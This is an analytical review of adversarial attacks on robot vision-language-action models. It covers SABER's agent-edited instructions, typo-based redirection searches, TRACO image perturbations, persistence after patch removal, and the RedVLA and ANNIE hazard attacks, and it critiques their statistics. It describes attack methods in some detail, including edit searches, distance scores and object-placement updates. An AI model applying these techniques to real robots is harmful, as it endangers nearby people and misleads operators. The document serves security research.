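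This also explains two benchmark results that seem to contradict SABER. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) concludes that VLA models tend to ignore their instructions completely, and *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) reports that their outputs stay the same even when the instruction is a string of meaningless tokens. These findings can't hold on Goal, where edits of about ten characters made the robots fail half the time.

### How much the training added

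SABER lowered π0.5's success rate by 16.7 points, compared with 14.5 for the untrained GPT-5 mini. SABER increased rollout length by a factor of 1.38 and constraint violations by a factor of 1.27, compared with 1.37 and 1.25 for GPT-5 mini. Wu and colleagues read these small but consistent differences as evidence of "measurable policy learning beyond prompt engineering alone".

The differences are far too small to support that. Under SABER's attack, π0.5 succeeded in 48 of 60 episodes. The standard error of such a rate is

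√(0.8 × 0.2 / 60) ≈ 0.052

or about 5 points. For the difference between two attackers measured separately, it is about 7 points, more than three times the observed gap of 2.2. To detect a gap of that size reliably, an experimenter would need roughly 5,000 rollouts for each attacker. Running both attackers from the same starting states would lower the number, though probably not to 60.

Some of the reported figures also don't fit an evaluation of 60 episodes. SABER's 16.7 points correspond to 10 episodes out of 60, but GPT-5 mini's 14.5 don't correspond to a whole number, because 8 episodes would be 13.3 points and 9 would be 15.0. For the agent trained without a cold start, the victim's success rate of 88.0% isn't a whole number of episodes out of 60 either. These figures may come from a different number of rollouts or from an average over several runs. Without knowing which, nobody can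 calculate a proper confidence interval for the comparison.

Training made a small model about as effective as the larger model that supplied its initial training examples, which is useful to anyone who wants to test robots cheaply on their own computer. SABER also made fewer tool calls and edited fewer characters than GPT-5 mini, by margins too large to be due to rounding. The smaller edits are expected, because SABER was trained with a penalty on edits. GPT-5 mini was not, and it edited an average of 169 characters, close to the limit of 200.

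The number of rollouts matters more to an attacker than the number of tool calls. Training used 224 episodes across 28 tasks, and ran a group of attacked rollouts each time it used an episode. Wu and colleagues don't compare this with the rollouts needed to search separately on each of the 12 test tasks, so their results don't show whether training an agent saves any robot time.

### Whether the edits are stealthy

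The word "stealthy" in SABER's full title is based on two measurements, tool calls and edited characters. Tool calls have little to do with stealth, because the editing tools run on the attacker's own computer before the robot receives anything, so an operator cannot count the calls.

The number of edited characters is more relevant, and it depends heavily on the objective. The averages below cover all six victim models.

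| Objective | Edited characters, all suites | Edited characters, Goal only |
|---|---|---|
| Task failure | 13.0 | 10.3 |
| More constraint violations | 64.0 | 50.0 |
| Longer action sequences | 122.1 | 130.3 |

An edit of 10 characters is two fifths the length of "put the bowl on the stove", enough to replace two short words. An operator who glanced at the sentence might miss the change, particularly if the new words made sense.

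Wu and colleagues measure an edit by the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. This number can't exceed the length of the longer text, so if 130 edits separate a 25-character instruction from its replacement, the replacement must be at least 130 characters long, more than five times the original. Anyone who knew the original command would consider this a large edit. The new instruction could still look innocent to someone who didn't, because a long request with a sensible-sounding safety check is less odd than a short one with a misspelt noun.

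The limit of 200 characters is loose, because it lets the attacker replace a short instruction with any text of up to 200 characters, including a translation. In *When Does Language Matter?*, a French translation reduced π0.5's success on Goal from 97.6% to 13.6%. Under SABER's attack, π0.5 still succeeded 53.3% of the time on the three Goal tasks tested. SABER evidently doesn't find the most harmful text within its budget, perhaps because its tools and the penalty on editing steer it away from such drastic changes.

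Two of the published figures make the edits hard to assess. Wu and colleagues state that the task-failure agent used 10.6% of the edit budget, but its 13.0 edited characters are only 6.5% of the 200 allowed. Dividing 13.0 by 122.1, the number of characters edited by the agent that prolongs rollouts, gives 10.6%. In the cold-start experiment, which concerns task failure, they report 76 edited characters for the fully trained agent instead of about 13. The same number appears in the comparison with GPT-5 mini, where it is probably an average over all three objectives. If so, the cold start made little difference to how much the agent edited, since the version without it changed 12 characters.

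Neither measurement shows whether the edited instruction still means the same thing, and it is also unclear whether VLA-Fool's edits preserve meaning. Changing "stove" to "plate" takes only four character substitutions, and some of SABER's tools encourage such changes, notably those that swap an attribute or add an objective. Puthumanaillam and colleagues explicitly rule this out in their own attack by requiring that the text not mention the attacker's goal and still read as the original command.

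Automatic checks of meaning are not very reliable either. Li, Tan and colleagues asked one language model to write paraphrases that preserved every object and goal, and a second to reject any that didn't. One of the researchers then read the 240 remaining paraphrases without knowing their type, and judged that 78 of them changed the task. SABER's agent is rewarded for making the robot fail, so it has a stronger incentive to change the task than a model told to preserve it. A study that asked people to read SABER's edited instructions and say what the robot should do would show how many of the 74 lost episodes were the robot's errors.

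### What harmless rewording does to the same models

Wu and colleagues didn't compare the agent with a program that uses the same tools at random and changes the same number of characters on the same episodes. They also didn't test gradient-optimised prompts or adversarial patches on these episodes, so their results don't show how the agent compares with older kinds of attack.

The closest available comparison is an experiment by Zhan and colleagues, who trained their own copies of π0 and π0.5 on LIBERO and tested them with damaged instructions. Shuffling the words lowered π0's average success over the four suites from 94.2% to 89.4% but did not change π0.5's. Masking part of the instruction, at the mildest of four levels, lowered success by 21.5 points for π0 and 2.5 for π0.5. SABER lowered it by 26.7 and 16.7 points, respectively. Light masking therefore did nearly as much damage to π0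 as SABER did. SABER did clearly more damage to π0.5, which is some evidence that its choice of edits matters.

Zhan and colleagues also had ChatGPT-5.2 rewrite LIBERO-Goal's instructions in five styles meant to keep the task the same. The table compares these results with SABER's.

| Instruction on Goal | π0's success | π0.5's success |
|---|---|---|
| Edited by SABER | 53.3% | 53.3% |
| Words replaced by synonyms | 91.4% | 95.0% |
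| Distracting clause added | 55.8% | 93.2% |
| Objects described by their use, not named | 7.4% | 30.4% |
| Task spelled out in steps | 28.4% | 90.6% |
| Irrelevant condition added | 42.4% | 68.6% |

Three of the five styles harmed π0 more than SABER did, and a fourth harmed it about as much. The styles affected π0.5 much less, and only the roundabout descriptions of objects harmed it more than SABER did. The comparison is rough because the copies of the models differ and SABER's figures come from 15 episodes on three tasks. Still, it suggests that a tester could match SABER on some models by trying a handful of styles and keeping the most harmful one.

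*IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) reports that harmless paraphrases alone left models with success rates between 51% and 82% on LIBERO-Para, a test built on the Goal suite. The average success rate on Goal under SABER's attack, 51.1%, is at the bottom of that range. The two evaluations did not use the same models, so an unknown part of SABER's damage on Goal could still be due to the agent rather than to rewording alone.

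A fixed addition to the instruction can do more harm than anything reported for SABER. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MOR*, tested seven models with four kinds of imperfect instruction: paraphrases, ambiguous requests, typing errors and requests with distracting content. Distracting content left OpenVLA-OFT with almost none of its normal success, even at the mildest level, though it kept about two thirds with the other three kinds. AVA-VLA failed in the same way, while the remaining five models kept between 60% and 73%. SABER was not tested on OpenVLA-OFT or AVA-VLA. A random search through SABER's clause tools might well find such a weakness, and a trained agent would be more useful on models with no single weak spot.

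### Limits and later work

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that SABER changes only text and that they ran all the experiments in simulation. An instruction that makes a simulated arm fail may affect a real one differently, because the cameras, lighting and timing differ. They plan to extend the attack to combinations of text and images, and to the intermediate plans that some policies generate before acting. DeepThinkVLA, the one model of the six that generates written reasoning, fell furthest on Goal, from 15 successes to 5. One model and 15 episodes are too few to attribute this drop to the reasoning stage.

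Later attack papers that cite SABER include *TrapVLA* (2026) and *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization*. Wu and colleagues released their code and the three trained agents, but nobody seems to have published an independent replication by December 2026. No published attack of this kind seems to use a current frontier model as the agent.

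SABER's results are for a three-billion-parameter attacker and a small commercial model from 2025. A stronger agent could probably judge better which words a policy depends on. A larger gain might come from letting the agent see how the robot responds to each draft before writing the next. SABER's agent gets no such feedback when it attacks a new task, so even a much more capable model would have to guess how the robot will respond.

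## Attacks optimised on the trajectories they cause

Like SABER's agent, an attacker who tunes a patch or a prompt on recorded images does not see how the robot responds. Suppose an attacker films the arm moving to the bowl and tunes a patch on those images. Once the patch is in view, it shifts the arm's path by a few centimetres, and the next camera image shows the gripper somewhere it never went in the recording. The patch then has to work on images that it helped create and that the attacker did not tune it on.

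Matching the attacker's desired actions more closely on recorded images therefore doesn't guarantee a better attack. *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (October 2026) compares four image perturbations in one simulated scene, three tuned on recordings and one on the robot's own attacked rollouts. The first three matched the desired actions more closely on the recordings, but only the fourth made the robot complete the attacker's task.

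Robot learning has the same problem. A robot that copies an expert's demonstrations has seen only the situations the expert got into. A small mistake can put it in an unfamiliar situation, where it will probably make a larger one. In 2011, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The robot acts on its own, and the expert then labels each state it visited with the action the expert would have taken. The robot trains on these labels together with all the earlier ones, and the process repeats. After several rounds, the training data cover the situations that the robot's own behaviour leads to.

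Two attacks from 2026 use this idea, one to find an altered instruction and the other to find an altered image. Neither needs a human expert to supply the labels, because the victim model can already do the attacker's task and can generate them itself.

### Four conditions on the altered instruction

In June 2026, Puthumanaillam and colleagues introduced "command-preserving trajectory redirection". The attacker picks a different task and has to make the robot complete it using an instruction that still reads as the original. If the original is "put the bowl on the stove" and the attacker wants the bowl on the plate, the altered instruction must meet four conditions.

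The altered text may differ from the original by at most 12 character edits. It must be readable, so a program rejects fragments, invisible characters and junk words. It must not reveal the attacker's goal. Before the search begins, the program compiles a list of forbidden words, including "plate", its synonyms and misspellings, and phrases such as "instead" or "ignore" that would cancel the original command. The altered text must also still express that command.

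Three automatic checks must agree that the altered instruction still describes the same task. The first corrects the spelling and verifies that the action, object, spatial relation and destination are unchanged. The second compares the altered instruction with every command available in the scene and requires the original to be clearly the closest. The third uses a language model to judge whether the original and altered instructions describe the same task. A typo in "stove" or an added "carefully" passes, but "near the stove" fails because it changes the spatial relation. No person reads the instructions during the search, although the researchers used human labels to tune the language-model judge.

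These conditions are much stricter than SABER's, but an operator could still easily notice a change such as a misspelt "stove", and would probably take it for a typing error.

### A search that follows the robot

The attacker first runs the robot twice from the same starting state, once with the original instruction and once with the direct instruction for the attacker's task, "put the bowl on the plate". The search goes ahead only if both rollouts succeed. The camera images from these two rollouts are the first data.

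For every image o, the program asks the victim model what it would do under each of the two instructions. These actions, A_orig and A_target, are the labels. The program then generates up to 512 variants of the original instruction by adding typing errors, spaces, punctuation, look-alike letters or a short harmless phrase, and discards those that break the four conditions. It asks the model for its action A under each remaining variant and calculates two distances:

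d_target = ‖A − A_target‖² / ‖A_orig − A_target‖²

d_orig = ‖A − A_orig‖² / ‖A_orig − A_target‖²

A variant with no effect gives d_orig = 0 and d_target = 1. One that makes the robot move exactly as if it had been told to use the plate gives d_orig = 1 and d_target = 0. The program favours variants whose d_target is low and below d_orig. It gives extra weight to images where the two labels differ most, because the arm reaches for the bowl in much the same way whether the bowl is going to the stove or the plate.

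The robot then attempts the task with up to 16 of the best variants. The program labels the images from up to four of these rollouts, including failed ones, and adds them to its data. In the next round, it therefore scores new variants on situations that earlier variants caused. The program runs at most eight rounds, so the robot makes up to 128 attempts for one instruction in one scene. When a variant succeeds, the program undoes its edits one at a time, tests each shorter version on the robot and keeps the shortest that works.

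The method needs the model's numerical actions for any image and instruction the attacker chooses, but not its gradients. Puthumanaillam and colleagues acknowledge that assuming this much black-box access may overestimate what an attacker could do against a locked-down robot.

### How early errors grow

The search rewards variants that, in the states they lead to, produce actions similar to those the direct instruction would produce. The tracking bound gives a mathematical reason for this. Let D_k be the distance between the state of the attacked rollout at query k and the state of a reference rollout, in which the robot follows the direct instruction. Let e_k be the difference between the actions that the two instructions produce in the attacked rollout's state at query k.

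The actions in the two rollouts can differ for two reasons. The altered text may produce a different action from the direct instruction, which contributes e_k. The robot may also be in a different place, which contributes at most L*·D_k, where L* measures how strongly the reference action changes with the state. If physics multiplies a difference in state by at most L_s and a difference in action by at most L_u, then

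D_{k+1} ≤ L_s D_k + L_u (e_k + L* D_k) = α D_k + L_u e_k, with α = L_s + L_u L*

Both rollouts start from the same state, so D_0 = 0. Applying the inequality K times gives

D_K ≤ L_u Σ α^(K−1−k) e_k

where k runs from 0 to K−1. Suppose that L_s and L_u are both 1 and L* is 0.5, so that α = 1.5. The table gives the largest possible distance between the two rollouts after one, two and three queries.

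| Error in the action | After query 1 | After query 2 | After query 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm at the first query only | 1 cm | 1.5 cm | 2.25 cm |
| 1 cm at the third query only | 0 | 0 | 1 cm |
| 1 cm at every query | 1 cm | 2.5 cm | 4.75 cm |

If the bowl counts as being on the plate whenever it lies within 5 cm of its final position in the reference rollout, the attack is guaranteed to succeed even in the third row. A fourth query raises the limit to 8.1 cm, so success is no longer guaranteed. After 20 queries the limit is 66 metres, which is too large to be useful for a robot on a table.

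This is partly because the bound doesn't account for corrections. A policy that steers the arm back towards its path raises α just as much as one that steers it further away. Puthumanaillam and colleagues don't estimate α for any robot, so the evidence that the attack works has to come from rollouts.

### Redirection rates and what they count

Puthumanaillam and colleagues tested the attack on nine open models that produce actions in different ways, including VLA-0, which writes its actions as ordinary text. An attack counted as successful only if the robot finished in the state the attacker wanted and failed the original task. The figures are averages over the four LIBERO suites.

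| Model | Success with the original instruction | Success with the direct instruction for the attacker's task | Attack success rate | Edited characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 94.2% | 91.7% | 97.5% | 2.6 |
| GR00T N1 | 93.9% | 92.6% | 96.8% | 2.5 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5% | 82.9% | 95.6% | 2.4 |
| SmolVLA | 88.8% | 85.4% | 94.7% | 3.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 94.8% | 93.9% | 3.8 |
| MolmoAct | 86.6% | 82.1% | 93.4% | 3.1 |
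| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 69.4% | 91.8% | 3.7 |
| Octo | 75.1% | 70.8% | 88.6% | 4.2 |
| VLA-0 | 94.7% | 91.9% | 82.8% | 5.4 |

The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time on seven of the nine models, with an average of about 3.4 edited characters. The paper calls the edit figures medians, but the median of whole numbers can't be 3.7, so they are probably means.

The attack success rate covers only episodes in which both the original and the direct instruction work. This makes sense for studying redirection, since nobody can redirect a robot to a task it can't do, but it makes the rates higher than an attacker would see across all episodes. For OpenVLA, the first two columns imply that both instructions worked in between 46% and 69% of episodes. If the remaining episodes count as failures, the attack redirected OpenVLA in roughly 42% to 64% of all episodes. The same calculation gives 84% to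 89% for π0.5.

The researchers also ran a new search for every episode and tested the resulting instruction once, from the same starting state and with a fixed random seed for models that use random noise. The simulated results therefore show how often the search finds a wording that works in a known scene, but not whether that wording would still work if someone moved the bowl by two centimetres.

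Luck explains only a small part of the search's success, although some searches might succeed by chance with up to 128 attempts per episode. In an experiment with π0.5 on the Goal suite, random edits that met the four conditions redirected the robot in 11.7% of episodes, whereas the full search did so in 95.1%.

The same experiment tests whether the search needs new data from the states the robot visits. When the program scored variants only on a fixed set of recorded images, it still redirected the robot in 54.8% of episodes. A version that lacked only the step of adding newly visited states to the data reached 79.3%, about 16 points below the full method.

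The search's query counts are harder to interpret. Puthumanaillam and colleagues report an average of 41.6 policy queries per successful attack for the full method and 1,846.3 for random edits. They define the count to include the two initial rollouts and the final test. But π0.5 executes five actions per query, and tasks in the Goal suite take about 100 actions, so those three rollouts alone should use about 60 queries. The reported numbers must be counts of something else, and are useful only for comparing the methods with each other.

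When told directly to do the attacker's task on the Object suite, OpenVLA-OFT did so in 97.2% of episodes. This is hard to reconcile with Li, Tan and colleagues' finding that the model largely ignores the instruction on that suite. The two teams may have used different copies of the model or different alternative tasks. The results on the Goal suite, where the instruction clearly matters, deserve more confidence. The attack success rate there ranged from 83.1% for VLA-0 to 97.9% for π0.5.

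### The corrupted destination word

Puthumanaillam and colleagues used activation patching in π0.5 to investigate why a typing error in "stove" sends the bowl to the plate instead of simply confusing the robot. They gave the model the same camera image twice, once with the original instruction and once with the altered one, and recorded the internal vectors it computed for each token at each layer. They then reran the altered instruction, replaced one of these vectors with its counterpart from the original run, and measured how the first few actions changed.

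Replacing the vectors for the fragments of the misspelt destination made the actions stop resembling the attacker's task, while replacing those for "put" or "bowl" had little effect. The misspelling breaks the word into unusual tokens, which the model seems to represent as something closer to the other destination. Correcting the spelling before the text reaches the model stops most of the attacks, which fits this explanation. However, the patching experiment covers only one example and only the start of the movement.

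To measure the rest of the rollout, the researchers saved the images from an attacked run and compared the actions the model produced for each image under the original, direct and altered instructions. Through most of the run, the altered instruction produced actions closer to those for the attacker's task, particularly when the two tasks required different movements. The attack evidently did more than push the arm off course at the start.

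A garbled destination might also make the robot fall back on a default task, as an empty instruction often does. This could explain occasional successes but not rates above 90%, because the researchers chose the attacker's task before each search, and the default task would match it only some of the time.

They also tested the attack on an SO-100, a small tabletop arm with five joints and a gripper. They trained π0.5, SmolVLA and GR00T N1 on 50 demonstrations of each of 20 tasks, then searched for the altered instructions on the arm itself, with a person resetting the objects after every attempt. They tested each finished instruction in 15 trials, moving the objects' starting positions by up to about 3 cm and turning them by up to about 15 degrees. The models performed the tasks reliably with the original instructions, but their success rates fell sharply with the altered ones.

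This test is harder than the simulation in one respect, because one wording has to work from 15 slightly different starts. But an attacker would need hours with the victim's robot, or with an identical one trained the same way, and someone to put the objects back.

### TRACO and the changing image

TRACO, the method in *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks*, applies the same principle to images and requires white-box access. The attacker makes one perturbation for a particular model and pair of tasks, for instance to make a robot put the bowl on top of the cabinet when the user asked it to put the bowl on the plate. The perturbation can be a patch or faint noise over the whole image, and stays the same at every query and every rollout.

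An offline attack records the robot doing the attacker's task and tunes the perturbation until the model, given the user's instruction, reproduces the recorded actions. TRACO runs the robot with the user's instruction and the current perturbation, and saves clean images of the states it reaches. It labels each image with the action the model outputs when instructed to use the cabinet. Then it adjusts the perturbation by gradient steps until the model outputs nearly the same actions when given the perturbed images and the user's instruction. Because the new perturbation leads the robot to different states, TRACO runs the robot again and obtains new labels.

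Not every state is equally useful. If the robot never grasps the bowl, a closer match on the placing movements can lower the average error without helping the attacker. TRACO therefore compares the gripper's path with that of a successful rollout of the attacker's task at a series of checkpoints. The last checkpoint that the robot reaches without first straying more than 4 cm from the path is the frontier. TRACO trains the perturbation on the frontier, where progress stalls, and also on the earlier checkpoints, because a change that fixes the grasp might spoil the approach. It minimises

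L = ½ (ℓ_F² + ℓ_P²)

where ℓ_F is the average error at the frontiers of the rollouts and ℓ_P is the average at the earlier checkpoints. The gradient of ½ℓ² is ℓ times the gradient of ℓ, so whichever group currently has the larger error has more influence on the next change.

Unlike DAgger, TRACO discards the labels from earlier rounds. In one comparison on new layouts, a version that used only the latest round's labels redirected the robot in 54.8% of rollouts, compared with 30.0% for a version that also kept the earlier labels. Keeping them was slightly worse than never updating the labels, which gave 35.2%. Earlier perturbations led the robot to states that the current one no longer reaches. A robot policy with billions of parameters can learn from all of its past states, but a single perturbation has much less capacity to fit them.

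The main tests used five models on LIBERO and one, InstructVLA, in SimplerEnv. The LIBERO models are StarVLA versions of well-known models such as PI and GR00T. StarVLA is a toolkit that combines public vision-language models with different action decoders. Each perturbation was tested on the layouts used to build it and on an equal number of new ones. The table shows the share of rollouts in which the robot completed the attacker's task.

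| Attack | Known layouts, offline | Known layouts, TRACO | New layouts, offline | New layouts, TRACO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise over the whole image, LIBERO | 46.9% | 85.2% | 43.2% | 75.9% |
| Patch, LIBERO | 46.6% | 53.5% | 46.2% | 50.6% |
| Patch matching actions only, InstructVLA | 8.8% | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.2% |
| Patch matching written reasoning only, InstructVLA | 11.2% | 30.4% | 10.4% | 20.0% |
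| Patch matching both (TRAP), InstructVLA | 64.0% | 72.8% | 44.0% | 53.6% |

Random perturbations of the same kind redirected the robot at a rate of at most 1.6% in any row, so very little of the optimised attacks' success can come from the mere presence of a perturbation in the image.

TRACO made all five models much easier to redirect with noise over the whole image, but this attack requires access to the camera's data because nobody can print noise over everything the camera sees. The gains for patches are much smaller. Patches built with TRACO worked better against PI, GR00T and FAST, made almost no difference against LangForce, and worked worse against OFT, where the rate fell from 23.6% to 19.2% on known layouts. Each of TRAP's two gains is only about one and a half times its standard error, based on 125 rollouts per condition.

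Extra computing time doesn't explain TRACO's advantage. For noise attacks on PI, TRACO took about 89 minutes per task, including about 50 rollouts, while the offline attack took 396 minutes and used no rollouts. In a separate test on the same model, rebuilding the labels raised success on new layouts from 35.2% to 54.8%, and choosing states by progress raised it further to 79.6%. For patches, new labels helped more than the choice of states, adding 12.8 points compared with 4.8.

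A patch may lose much of its effect if an operator rewords the instruction. Paraphrasing the instruction cut the success rate of TRAP patches built with TRACO from 72.8% to 19.6% on known layouts. Noise built with TRACO for the LIBERO models was much less sensitive to wording and still succeeded in 81.2% of rollouts after a paraphrase. The TRAP patches succeeded in at most 12.0% of rollouts on a variant of InstructVLA that doesn't write out its reasoning.

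The team also printed patches and fixed them to the wall behind an SO-101 arm running StarVLA's version of GR00T. When told to pick up a toy bee, the robot picked up a watch in 8 of 15 trials with TRACO's patch and in 4 of 15 with the offline patch. Without a patch it always picked up the bee, so the patches did redirect it. The difference between the patches is less certain, because a gap at least this large would appear about one time in four if both were equally effective.

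TRACO also depends on the victim model's ability to complete the attacker's task. If an early perturbation leaves the arm in an awkward position from which the model can't do so even when instructed directly, its outputs are poor labels.

### After someone removes the patch

If an attack works partly through the states it causes, removing it may not save the task. *Beyond Patch Removal* (Enhao Wu, Guo et al., 2026), by a different team from the one that built SABER, measured how much of the damage remains after removal.

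One study tested OpenVLA-OFT on the Long and Goal suites with EDPA patches, which an attacker optimises without any rollouts, pasted into both camera images. With the patch in view throughout, the success rate fell from 91% to 9% on Long and from 94% to 20% on Goal. In the main experiment, the simulator's state was saved at several points in the attacked rollout and restored without the patch, and the same model then continued with the steps it had left.

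LIBERO's standard saved state omits the gripper's last internal command, the image the model was about to use, and some settings that determine where fixtures appear. Two rollouts from the same saved state could therefore diverge for reasons unrelated to the attack. Enhao Wu and colleagues added the missing information and verified that a restored rollout matched the original rollout action for action.

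Any disturbance can leave a robot in a worse position, so the experiment compared the adversarial patch with three non-adversarial disturbances. One was a patch of random pixels in the same place. The other two had no patch and instead added an error to each of the robot's actions, as large as the one the adversarial patch had caused. In one, the direction of the error was random for each action. In the other, it was chosen at random and kept constant throughout the rollout. The table gives the share of episodes in which the robot still completed its task after the disturbance ended. The onset is the point at which the adversarial patch began to change the actions by more than a random patch usually does. Five chunks correspond to two seconds of movement.

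| Suite and time of removal | Adversarial patch | Equal errors, constant direction | Equal errors, changing direction | Random patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, at onset | 77.9% | 92.2% | 97.4% | 94.8% |
| Long, five chunks later | 36.2% | 87.0% | 89.9% | 95.7% |
| Goal, at onset | 96.8% | 100% | 98.9% | 100% |
| Goal, five chunks later | 39.3% | 85.4% | 93.3% | 93.3% |

Undisturbed robots completed all of these episodes, so lack of time alone can't explain the failures. Two seconds after onset, the gap between the adversarial patch and equally large errors in a constant direction was 50.7 points on Long (95% confidence interval 37.7 to 62.3). The gap was positive for all ten tasks on Long and nine of ten on Goal.

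The original OpenVLA recovered even less often. Five chunks after onset, it completed 3.0% of episodes following the adversarial patch and 42.4% following the random one, although only 33 episodes were available. The two models share a backbone, so this test mainly shows that the effect doesn't depend on how a model produces its actions.

Every failed rollout ended because time ran out. The robots hadn't wrecked the scene, and no object left the workspace. On Goal, the arm had hardly touched anything when the patch disappeared, but it was apparently too badly positioned for the model to get back to the task in time. Some of these rollouts might have succeeded with a longer time limit.

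It is still unclear why the patch leads to worse positions than other errors of the same size. Its errors point in similar directions from one query to the next, but so do the constant-direction control's. That control's direction is chosen at random and may do little harm if it mostly turns the wrist. Repeating the patch's own average direction as a control would be a stricter test.

A defender's reaction time matters as much as whether a patch detector works. A recovery module that the team trained also helped far less after five chunks than after one. All of these results come from one type of patch in simulation. Neither redirection study tested what happens if someone corrects the instruction or removes the patch halfway through. By then the robot may already be carrying the bowl towards the wrong place, but the original instruction might still turn it back.

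### Many rollouts, one fixed change

Both redirection attacks are single-shot in use, although the attacker needs tens of rollouts or more to build them.

In *Breaking Flow-Matching Embodied Policies with Trajectory-Coupled Adversarial Perturbations* (Pan, Guo and colleagues, 2026), "trajectory" means the steps by which π0.5 turns random numbers into a chunk of actions, not the robot's behaviour over a rollout. The attack is designed to make the robot fail. Each time the model plans, the attack takes 40 gradient steps to calculate new noise for the camera image, so it needs the model's weights and live access to the camera data. Although the noise changes throughout the rollout, it is optimised only for its effect on the next few actions, not on the whole trajectory it causes.

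Neither redirection attack uses a language-model agent. TRACO repeats a fixed cycle of rollouts and gradient steps. The instruction search is slightly closer to the definition of an agentic attack, because it uses several kinds of edit, more often those that worked well in earlier rounds. But it also follows a fixed routine, and its language model only checks whether an edit preserves the instruction's meaning.

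## Attacks that rearrange the scene or act during the run

An attacker who can reach the table can lay a knife on the rim of the bowl, or push the bowl aside just as the gripper arrives, without altering an image or an instruction. The knife is an ordinary object, although the attacker may have searched over several rollouts to choose its position. Pushing the bowl requires no search, but the attacker has to time it correctly. Neither attack fits a simple division between patches prepared in advance and instructions written by an agent.

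### Ordinary objects in the arm's path

*RedVLA*, published in April 2026, tests whether a robot will do something physically dangerous while following a harmless instruction. The tester adds one object to the scene without changing the instruction or the model.

The method first uses a program to follow the gripper's path in normal rollouts and mark three kinds of critical region: where the gripper closes, where it repeatedly moves up and down, and where it travels a long way in a short time. The tester chooses a hazard, such as the robot picking up a knife, and puts a suitable object in one of these regions. The tester then checks that the hazard can occur and that the original task is still possible, using one VLA model as a stand-in for the others. In one scene for "put the bowl on the stove", the knife lay along the bowl's rim. The robot gripped the knife instead of the bowl and carried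 it for the rest of the task.

The first position may not work with every model or on every attempt, so the program moves the object after each rollout in which the hazard doesn't occur:

pₖ₊₁ = pₖ + α (x* − pₖ) / ‖x* − pₖ‖

Here pₖ is the object's position in rollout k, α is the step length and x* is a point on the path the gripper has just taken. For a collision, x* is the point where the gripper came closest to the object. For an unwanted grasp, it is the nearest point where the gripper closed. If the gripper passes three centimetres to the left of a wine bottle, the program moves the bottle one centimetre left for the next rollout. The program halves the step if objects would overlap, and it stops when the hazard occurs or after ten iterations.

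*RedVLA* describes this update as gradient ascent, but the program computes no gradient. It relies on the assumption that the robot is more likely to hit or grasp an object closer to its path. An attacker therefore needs to know where the gripper went, but not the model's weights.

The attack is physical. It adapts during construction, because each position depends on the previous rollout, but the attacker changes nothing once the robot starts. The search isn't agentic, because it repeats one kind of step. Unlike a patch or an adversarial 3D object, the attack contains no optimised texture. It uses only ordinary objects, such as a knife, a bottle or a book, so checking the table for strange patterns would not reveal it. A bottle in the arm's path also makes the robot's original movements dangerous, which a patch does not do.

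Retyping the instruction would do little to stop such an attack. In one test, replacing the instruction with random characters only reduced the rate of unsafe behaviour from 93.2% to 84.7%.

### Three kinds of safety cost

*RedVLA* defines hazards with yes-or-no conditions, written φ, that a simulator can check at every step. A state-level cost arises from a single event, such as gripping a knife. A cumulative cost arises when an event happens too often:

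Σₜ φ(sₜ, aₜ) > η

Knocking a bowl once may be harmless, for example, but the robot incurs a cost if it knocks the bowl more than three times. A conditional cost applies only when two events happen in order, such as turning on the stove and then putting a bottle on it.

The table shows how often the search produced the chosen hazard. The first four rows weight every scenario equally, using the success rates and scenario counts that *RedVLA* reports.

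| Safety cost | Scenarios | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-level | 99 | 94.9% | 94.9% | 96.6% |
| Cumulative | 22 | 88.2% | 89.1% | 96.8% |
| Conditional | 14 | 26.4% | 89.3% | 94.3% |
| All, scenarios weighted equally | 135 | 86.7% | 93.4% | 96.4% |
| All, as published | 135 | 64.9% | 90.5% | 95.5% |

The published averages give equal weight to ten groups of scenarios, although the largest group has 35 scenarios and several have only three. This weighting has little effect on the average for π0.5 but a large effect on OpenVLA's. *RedVLA* concludes that more capable models tend to be more vulnerable. For OpenVLA, nearly all of the difference comes from the 14 conditional scenarios, in which the robot must complete one step before the next becomes dangerous. OpenVLA often fails at such long tasks, so it avoids some accidents because it never reaches the dangerous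 step.

The 95.5% for π0.5 is the highest average in the study. Each scenario had ten trials with different random seeds, and each trial allowed up to ten search iterations, so the figure measures how often a search succeeds rather than how often a finished scene causes the hazard. When the researchers replayed the refined scenes on π0.5, the hazard occurred in 59.3% of single attempts and at least once in five attempts 87.7% of the time.

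Refining the position helped little against this model. The initial placements caused the hazard in 57.0% of single attempts, only 2.3 points less than the refined ones. Scenes refined on OpenVLA were more effective against π0.5, at 65.4%. Across all pairs of models, refinement added about 10 points for one attempt and 12 for five. Much of the 95.5% must therefore come from choosing a good region and trying repeatedly.

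A test on real Franka arms running π0 and π0.5 is also stronger evidence for the choice of region than for the search. The researchers placed a knife on the target object and cups along the arm's path. The robot grasped the knife or knocked over the cups in more than 80% of trials, with ten trials per task. A careless person could create the same scene, so these results concern everyday safety as much as security.

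### Choosing a target for every frame

An attacker who can alter the camera's data can make a new change at every moment of the run. In *ANNIE*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used this access to make robots violate safety rules based on ISO/TS 15066, an international specification for robots that work alongside people. They call a violation critical if a hazardous tool comes too close to a person, dangerous if the robot moves too fast or releases an object too early, and risky if the robot hits something it should not touch.

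A goal such as "bring the knife close to the person" doesn't specify what the robot should do in each frame. The attack-leader model, a small neural network, makes that translation. It receives the current camera images and the type of violation, and outputs a direction and a strength. The direction indicates whether to increase, decrease or leave alone each of four action values, three for movement and one for the gripper. If aₜ is the action that the policy would choose from the clean image, the attacker's target is

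ãₜ = aₜ + Δaₜ

where Δaₜ combines the direction and the strength. A gradient method then makes small changes to the image so that the policy's output moves towards ãₜ. This requires the policy's weights as well as live access to the camera data. When Huang and colleagues built the changes on a substitute model instead, the success rate against one policy fell from 50% to 10%.

They trained a separate leader for each of nine simulated tasks, with about 240 demonstrations per task. In the main experiment, which perturbed every frame, the attack caused a violation in an average of 66% of runs with the policy Baku and 50% with ACT. The rates for individual categories are uncertain. The results table implies 72% for critical violations, 52% for dangerous ones and 50% for risky ones, but the paper's introduction gives 52%, 67% and 50%.

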